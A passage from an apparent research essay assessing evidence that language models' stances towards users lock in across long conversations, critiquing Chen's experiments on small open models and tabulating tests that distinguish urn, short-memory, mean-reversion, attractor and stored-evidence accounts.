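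But the urn explanation also requires the model's new replies to add to the lasting difference, and Chen's result doesn't establish that. The turns that set up each stance were still in the history, and the neutral messages gave no sign that the relationship had changed. The model may have been using the old turns as evidence, as it does with facts, and retaining a fact such as the user's name for twenty turns isn't lock-in. In a related experiment, facts about the user kept 78% of their effect after the original prompt was gone, preferences about topics kept 58%, and the stance towards the user kept 46%.

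An experimenter could check for feedback by replacing the model's replies during the neutral stretch with bland text. If the stances stayed 60 points apart, the original turns would be enough to explain the gap. If the gap shrank, the replaced replies had helped maintain it.

Chen calls the effect lock-in but withdraws any claim that the model has two stable states. Showing two stable states would require pushing a long conversation step by step towards dependence and then back, to see whether the stance changes at a different point on the return. Chen did not run the return half. The lack of any rebound also suggests that neither stance resists disturbance, but David's criterion for distinct paths requires each path to be stable against small disturbances.

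The evidence also comes from small open models (Qwen3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Yi-1.5-9B) and mostly artificial conversations. A special prompt was not essential, since a conversation that already encouraged dependence kept 93% of the effect with a generic assistant prompt. But Chen chose both starting stances, so the experiment doesn't show that identical runs would separate by chance. The score is also reliable only near its ends, so it could miss a slow drift through the middle. Human raters agreed well on extreme replies (0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) but hardly at all on those in the middle.

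### Tests that separate the models

The table compares the accounts on five tests. "Stored evidence" means the model bases its stance on the whole history but does not treat its own new replies as further evidence. The short-memory row assumes λ is well below 1, and the attractor row assumes one attractor per model. "Early change" means replacing an early reply and letting the model rewrite everything after it.

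Different models may fit different features of the same conversation. Its tone might approach an attractor while its layout follows an urn model, so an experimenter should run the tests on each feature separately.

| Model | Identical reruns | Order of earlier replies | Longer conversation | Early change | Deleting earlier replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pólya urn | Settle at different mixtures | No effect if the counts are equal | Differences last, and new replies matter less | Lasts, and matters more than a late change | Restores the starting odds |
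| Short memory | Share the same long-run odds | The latest replies matter most | No further effect after a few turns | Fades by a factor of λ per turn | Matters only for the latest replies |
| Mean reversion | Fluctuate around one level | Recent disturbances matter most | Differences shrink | Fades | No lasting effect |
| Single attractor | End in the same region | No lasting effect | Conversations become more alike | Fades | The pattern returns as the conversation continues |
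| Stored evidence | End alike if the evidence is the same | No effect if the evidence is the same | Differences last without growing | Lasts only if it changes the evidence | Matters only if it removes evidence |
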